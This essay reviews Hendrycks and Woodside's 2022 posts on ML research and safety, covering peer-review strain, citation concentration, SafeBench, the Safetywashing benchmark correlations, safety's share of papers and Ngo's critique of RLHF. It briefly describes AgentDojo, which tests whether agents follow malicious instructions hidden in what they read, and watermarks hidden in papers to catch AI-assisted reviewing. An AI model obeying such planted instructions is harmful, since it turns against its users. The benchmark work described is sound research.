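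The system that Hendrycks and Woodside defended in 2022 has since come under much greater pressure as submissions have grown. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, and ICLR seems likely to pass 60,000 for its 2027 meeting. The best source for ICML 2026 is the official fact sheet (ICML, 2026), which lists 24,661 main-track submissions, of which the conference accepted 6,552. Two papers give other counts, possibly from different stages of the process. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) has 24,371, and *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 26,600.

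The number of papers was growing long before AI could write them, but AI has made the problem worse. ICLR (2026) found that many submissions cited works that did not exist, and rejected every paper in which people had confirmed an invented reference. Boos mentions that the company GPTZero found more than 100 such citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

Reviewers use AI too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from an AI-text detector that classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. ICML had two policies, one that banned AI in reviewing and one that allowed limited help (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers hid watermarks in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban after agreeing to it, and rejected 497 papers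 as a result.

Another conference, AAAI, openly added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers, for less than a dollar per paper, without replacing any human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to focus on minor issues.

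Baumann and colleagues are more worried about AI replacing human reviewers. Their AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so reviews at a conference run by them could look more consistent without being any better. Having a language model rewrite a paper without adding any new science also raised its AI scores by 0.45 points on average. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may well review better, but checking this would require comparing them with something other than one another.

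Hendrycks and Woodside considered anonymity essential for honest criticism. At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and published the names of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers assigned new area chairs and reset the scores to what they had been before authors replied.

Conferences have responded by limiting submissions. For 2027, ICLR allows 20 papers per author, and new authors may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no such reviewer, and those that reached full review were accepted at roughly half the usual rate. The 20-paper cap will barely reduce the load, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate from a simulation that the new-author rule would cut reviewing hours by about 4%, and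 that 76% of the papers it blocked would be led by authors in their first cycle. They are promoting their own reviewing system, and their model simplifies the rule, but the cut would have to be several times larger to make much difference.

Some of the most important work no longer goes through peer review. Su and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek release much of their research as reports because they will not wait for a conference. This weakens the post's claim that nearly all the most important ML papers appear at conferences. Some researchers now suggest abandoning review and letting readers decide through social media and software ratings, which is roughly the judging of papers by upvotes that Hendrycks and Woodside rejected. Su and colleagues also reject it, because an ordinary reader cannot evaluate so many papers without a filter.

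### A few papers and a few people

Whatever reviewers think of them, most published papers have little influence. Hendrycks and Woodside counted citations to papers from 12 leading conferences and found a long-tailed distribution, in which a few cases account for most of the total. Of the 5,155 papers published in 2016:

- the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations;
- the top 0.1%, about five papers, received 30.4%;
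- one paper, which introduced a training method called Adam, received 11.6%;
- the bottom half received 2.8%.

Citations are spread almost as unevenly across researchers as across papers. Among the 26,381 people who were first author of at least one paper at these conferences between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to first-author papers. Kaiming He, who led the work on residual connections, received 3.5% by himself. The most cited researchers published more papers than others, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

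Citation counts favour general tools. Anyone who trains a network with Adam may cite the Adam paper, whatever the network is for. A paper that changes how a few hundred specialists think will never be cited as often.

### Ability, luck and the Matthew effect

Hendrycks and Woodside infer that researchers differ enormously in ability and that the best deserve the most attention. To show that success is not just luck, they took researchers whose first lead-author paper at one of these conferences appeared in 2015 and compared citations to their 2016–2017 papers with citations to their 2018–2020 papers. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale.

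A correlation of 0.55 means that early citations predict about 30% of the variation in later ones (0.55 squared). That rules out pure luck, but early success is still a weak guide to any one person's future. If each period's citations are partly luck, a lasting personal advantage could account for more than 30% of the variation. In the simplest model, where each period's citations are the sum of a fixed personal factor and fresh luck, the fixed factor would account for 55%.

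But that factor does not have to be ability. The post describes the Matthew effect, the tendency of early success to bring resources and attention that produce further success. A student with one successful paper is more likely to get a good adviser, a fellowship, computing power and strong collaborators, and search engines rank the student's work higher. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that some professors are only moderately better than average and became famous because they were lucky at the start. The Matthew effect would also make citations in two successive periods correlate. So would people staying in their subfields, since a vision paper typically attracted far more citations than a robotics paper.

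The review experiments make the Matthew effect more plausible. Hendrycks and Woodside report that doctoral students at leading universities typically publish two lead-author papers at top conferences in five or six years. If a different committee would have rejected about half of all accepted papers, some of the difference between a promising student and an unpromising one is due to which reviewers they got. But rejection often only delays publication. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the rejected 2014 papers they traced came out at other venues. A fairer test would follow researchers whose early papers were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, because those decisions are close to random.

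How much this matters depends on why someone wants to identify the top researchers. Someone trying to influence the field can start with the researchers others already cite, whatever the reason for those citations. But deciding which researcher is right about a technical question requires evidence of judgment, and citations are much weaker evidence of judgment than of influence.

### Weighing an expert's opinion

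Hendrycks and Woodside's advice on judging experts is better than their inference from the long tail. They would start with a researcher's track record but adjust it for the money, staff and computing power behind it, because someone who manages a large industrial laboratory can collect highly cited papers without contributing many of the ideas. Nobody has a formula for this adjustment, but attempting it at least makes us ask how much the researcher contributed.

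They also warn that skill transfers poorly when new methods replace old ones. Researchers who excelled at the statistical methods of the 2000s were strong in mathematics and optimisation, which did not help them much with the trial and error of deep learning. Most switched, but few of the leaders stayed at the top. The exceptions included computer vision researchers such as Jitendra Malik and Trevor Darrell, whose earlier work had called for skills similar to those deep learning needs. Success in two very different areas is therefore better evidence of general ability than one spectacular success, but it is so rare that experts can usually be trusted only within their speciality. The 0.55 correlation covers five years in which deep learning was already dominant, so it is weak evidence of how researchers fare when methods change.

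Incentives can also influence what researchers believe and work on. A researcher who is good at mathematics has an incentive to believe that theory is important, and one without a large computing budget has an incentive to believe that scale matters less and that AGI is further away. Leading laboratories have little reason to hope for a new paradigm. People who work on capabilities have a strong motive to believe that AI poses no catastrophic risk, because otherwise they would have to feel guilty or change jobs. Funding also affects research topics, since most academic funding in the United States comes from government grants and students usually work on whatever their adviser's grant covers.

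Hendrycks and Woodside apply the same reasoning to their own readers. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and the rationalists associated with LessWrong have an incentive to believe that the most important research happens in their own communities, where most of their contacts are. Hendrycks and Woodside could have applied this reasoning to themselves too, since Hendrycks built a reputation on benchmarks and a widely used piece of neural network engineering, and the post favours metrics, tinkering and citation counts over theory. Having a motive to believe something does not make it false, and almost everyone in the field has such a motive, so incentives are mainly useful for deciding whose claims need outside evidence.

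## How safety research could win over machine learning researchers

Hendrycks counted the safety papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and put them at about 2% of the total. In the second post, he and Woodside say that safety should probably make up more than 30% of all ML research, though they do not explain the figure.

Hendrycks and Woodside also describe a cultural obstacle. AI had a history of overpromising, so researchers considered talk of AGI disreputable and often dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. "Safety" was also a toxic word, though it was becoming more acceptable through its association with respectable topics such as reliability. Safety advocates had made things worse by complaining a lot and contributing few good papers. Most ML researchers hope their work will do a great deal of good, so they reacted badly to warnings from people who had accomplished little in the field.

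These are mostly Hendrycks's own impressions, since nobody had recently surveyed experts about safety. A few weeks later, the research group AI Impacts began surveying people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Of those who answered, 69% thought society should give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, and they could express support for safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Still, Hendrycks may have mistaken a dislike of talk about superintelligence for a dislike of safety research.

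### A plan spread over several posts

The plan starts with the second post's claim that ML researchers are good at any problem that has a clear metric and suitable rewards. Someone who wants them to work on honesty, for example, should first produce a good test of honesty. The fourth post adds that designing a metric is one of the few ways a single person can redirect many others' work.

In the third post, on safety culture, Hendrycks and Woodside cited the view of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, that it is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. They thought it unrealistic to make safety a norm in ML straight away, because researchers first had to accept the arguments and have something concrete to do. They recommended grants, workshops and prizes because the field most lacked interesting tasks that people could start immediately and the money to finish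 them.

Hendrycks and Woodside paid special attention to leading researchers, because experiments on the most advanced systems would be so expensive that very few people would direct them. Most of these researchers were unsympathetic to safety, and the pair did not think money would change their minds. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, had all kept university posts even though companies would have paid for more of their time. Such researchers respond to interesting problems and to colleagues with a record in ML, so safety advocates should contribute much more than they complain.

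The second post advises building things that outlast a change of methods, and the third recommends that the community diversify across several lines of research.

The fourth post illustrates capabilities externalities with a graph of image classifiers. The classifiers that label ordinary pictures most accurately also tend to be the best at detecting abnormal ones, so a researcher can make apparent progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, the anomaly detection score would reach only about 88%. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that beat this trend, and they asked anyone claiming a safety gain to also measure the effect on general capabilities.

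The plan uses money and prestige to attract researchers who do not much care about existential risk, but their work may drift towards whatever earns the next grant. The third post acknowledges this danger and proposes that people who do care should maintain the field and check that the research stays relevant.

### Prizes, courses and a public statement

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, put much of the plan into practice. It ran courses, organised an ML safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 and gave safety researchers free use of its computing cluster. It also set up SafeBench, a competition that at first offered up to $500,000 for benchmark ideas. A later round, which ended in 2025, divided $250,000 among eight benchmarks. One of the top winners, AgentDojo, tests whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Another, Cybench, is a set of hacking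 exercises.

AgentDojo is close to the kind of benchmark the sequence describes, since it gives researchers a clear score to improve. Cybench measures how dangerous a model could be, so a high score is a warning. Both are useful, but researchers might have built them without a prize. There seems to be no evidence on whether SafeBench drew people into safety research who would otherwise have worked on something else.

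The plan contributed less to the Center's best-known success, a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A year earlier, the third post had warned that starting with existential risk could backfire.

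ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and Hinton has said that the abilities of recent language models changed his mind. LeCun had seen the same models and did not sign. It is hard to attribute either man's decision to the sequence.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fourth post's demand for measurement by testing safety benchmarks. Hendrycks had the idea for the study. "Safetywashing" means presenting a general improvement in AI as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

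Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and 12 common tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one such test usually do well on the others, so a single number can capture most of the differences between models. The researchers calculated this number by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models vary most. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

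A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, ordinary capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
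| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

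Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Developers could raise their scores on these just by training a bigger model.

The result for ETHICS is awkward for Hendrycks, who helped create it. The fourth post had recommended research on machine ethics partly because it seemed unlikely to raise capabilities. The correlation makes ETHICS scores poor evidence of moral progress, though it does not show that machine ethics research makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge behave like other knowledge tests, but that tests of how a model acts may not. They caution against relying on this distinction without measuring.

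Their clearest example of a flawed metric concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of the calibration error and the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09. The second model has the better (lower) score only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the calibration error alone.

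Ren and colleagues think that designers should build this kind of control into a benchmark, because developers ignore instructions about how to use it. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison.

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. A measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%, and closely related models increase the uncertainty. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and a high one may mean that the problem will shrink as models improve, in which case safety researchers should probably work on something else.

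Better scores of this kind need not make AI safer overall, because a more capable model can also do more harm. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a summary of its author's intuitions, similarly judges that newer models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

### Safety's share of the field since 2022

The latest count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The 30% that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted would have been about 6,000 papers in 2025.

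Hendrycks's count and Silva and Oduro's define safety differently, so the threefold difference between them doesn't mean that safety's share has tripled. Silva and Oduro count work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They put uncertainty estimation and the robustness of narrow vision models in a separate category, whereas *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others, treats robustness as a safety problem. By the narrower definition, safety made up only about 0.7% of papers in 2021 and 2022 combined. Silva and Oduro cite *Safetywashing* as a reason for not counting general gains in reliability, so Hendrycks's later work helped justify excluding topics that his earlier work had included.

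Their count also leaves out companies' own reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some of the work the sequence called for would appear.

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; red-teaming, which looks for ways to make a model misbehave; and alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 are mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy AI. This figure understates the interest in these topics, because each paper has only one main topic and some interpretability research is meant to help detect deception. Even so, it is very small for a field that publicly justifies its work by the risk of catastrophe.

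Safety's share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. ChatGPT and the public debate that followed it are much more likely causes than a sequence of forum posts from 2022. Researchers could now study chatbots with obvious faults, and many of the papers on attacking them could hardly have been written earlier. The sequence and the Center's programmes may have helped some people take advantage of this, but the count does not separate their influence from that of other causes.

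Growth has not won over the critics who worried Hendrycks and Woodside in the third post, who think that safety distracts from fairness and present injustice. Silva and Oduro, who are among these critics, argue that the field treats racism as outside its scope, and they found no safety paper whose abstract names Black communities. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. They acknowledge that some of this gap arises because their definitions assign most research on social bias to ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, looked at who writes papers with whom and also found the two fields separated, although they counted robustness and explainability as safety.

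### What researchers think of the risk

Researchers' opinions seem to have changed less than their output. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, almost the same share as before ChatGPT's release. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

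If most researchers already favoured safety work in 2022, the main difficulty was probably a lack of good problems, suitable models to study and perhaps funding, rather than a need for persuasion. This supports the third post's emphasis on tasks that people can start at once, though ChatGPT probably led to more of those tasks than any safety organisation did.

More AI researchers sympathize with AI safety than know much about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who know least about them are the least worried. Teaching people the arguments might make them more concerned, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey cannot show how much difference teaching would make.

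### Attention and progress

The third and fourth posts give some of the practical advice that Rogers, the LessWrong commenter, had found missing from the second. But Rogers also doubted that influence over the ML community would achieve much, writing that attention alone does not lead to progress, or even to more hours of work.

Attention has since brought many hours of work, as the growth in papers shows. Progress is harder to establish, particularly when so many safety benchmarks mostly measure something else. Rogers also objected to the suggestion that ML researchers could make significant progress on safety without really changing what they did. The present field supports some of that worry, since about 94% of its papers rely on automated metrics and few address the dangers that are hardest to reduce to a score.

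Hendrycks and Woodside would readily accept the first of these facts. They argue in the fourth post that work on present systems gives quick feedback and can lower the risk step by step, whereas researchers who start from an imagined superintelligence can rarely tell whether they are making progress. This is a reasonable defence of metrics in general, but it does not help with a danger for which nobody has yet found a good metric. In that case, the plan depends on someone doing the slower conceptual work first.

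A reader of the third post raised a different problem, that a company with a strong safety culture might lose to a less careful competitor. The fourth post partly answers this by saying that researchers should make safety features cheaper and easier to use, but a feature that makes AI safer and more convenient also helps companies sell it.

### When alignment research advances capabilities

In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade. He says their work helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AGI in the name of safety, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result.

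Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Some of its developers saw it as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, and human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. ChatGPT drew on the same techniques and brought billions of dollars into the field. DeepMind's Sparrow, which its developers also presented as alignment research, was important for the later Gemini models.

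Paul Christiano, one of the researchers Ngo criticises, has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success and that ordinary training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo thinks the InstructGPT comparison makes this implausible. But the comparison may overstate RLHF's benefit, because the model had been trained to please the same kind of raters who judged it. Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, but is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intended should not have great power.

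Ngo's criticism is not aimed at Hendrycks and Woodside. He calls the approach he criticizes "pragmatic alignment", notes that this differs from Hendrycks's "pragmatic AI safety", and takes no firm position on how much the two overlap. The fourth post had warned against learning from human preferences in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Its reasoning was that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them is likely to make it more capable.

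Hendrycks and Woodside proposed measuring a method's effect on capabilities as a safeguard, but this might not have stopped RLHF. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT initially did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, so a researcher who used only those tests could have concluded that RLHF had no capabilities externality. Tests of helpfulness or instruction following, both of which the fourth post lists as general capabilities, would have shown one, so the result depends on who chooses the tests. The correlations in *Safetywashing* would have cast doubt on human preference as a safety metric, but they compare existing models and cannot predict what a new technique will do.

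Benchmarks also don't measure investment. Hendrycks and Woodside recognised that companies are more willing to deploy systems that seem safe, but considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. If Ngo is right about ChatGPT, making models pleasant and reliable enough for ordinary people to use had an enormous effect.

Even a good test needs someone to enforce it. A company has little reason to give up a profitable method just because it also raises capabilities, and companies now publish much of their research without outside review. Researchers who hold back get hardly any credit. One commenter on Ngo's post said that in early 2023 a small research group saw obvious ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write about them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and finding money, while a group that published such ideas might have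 become famous.

The safeguard is more likely to succeed where someone other than the developer controls funding or publication. A funder or conference could require researchers to report how a method affects scores on an agreed set of capabilities tests, including tests of usefulness. A competition like SafeBench could ask every entrant to report a capabilities correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety evaluations.
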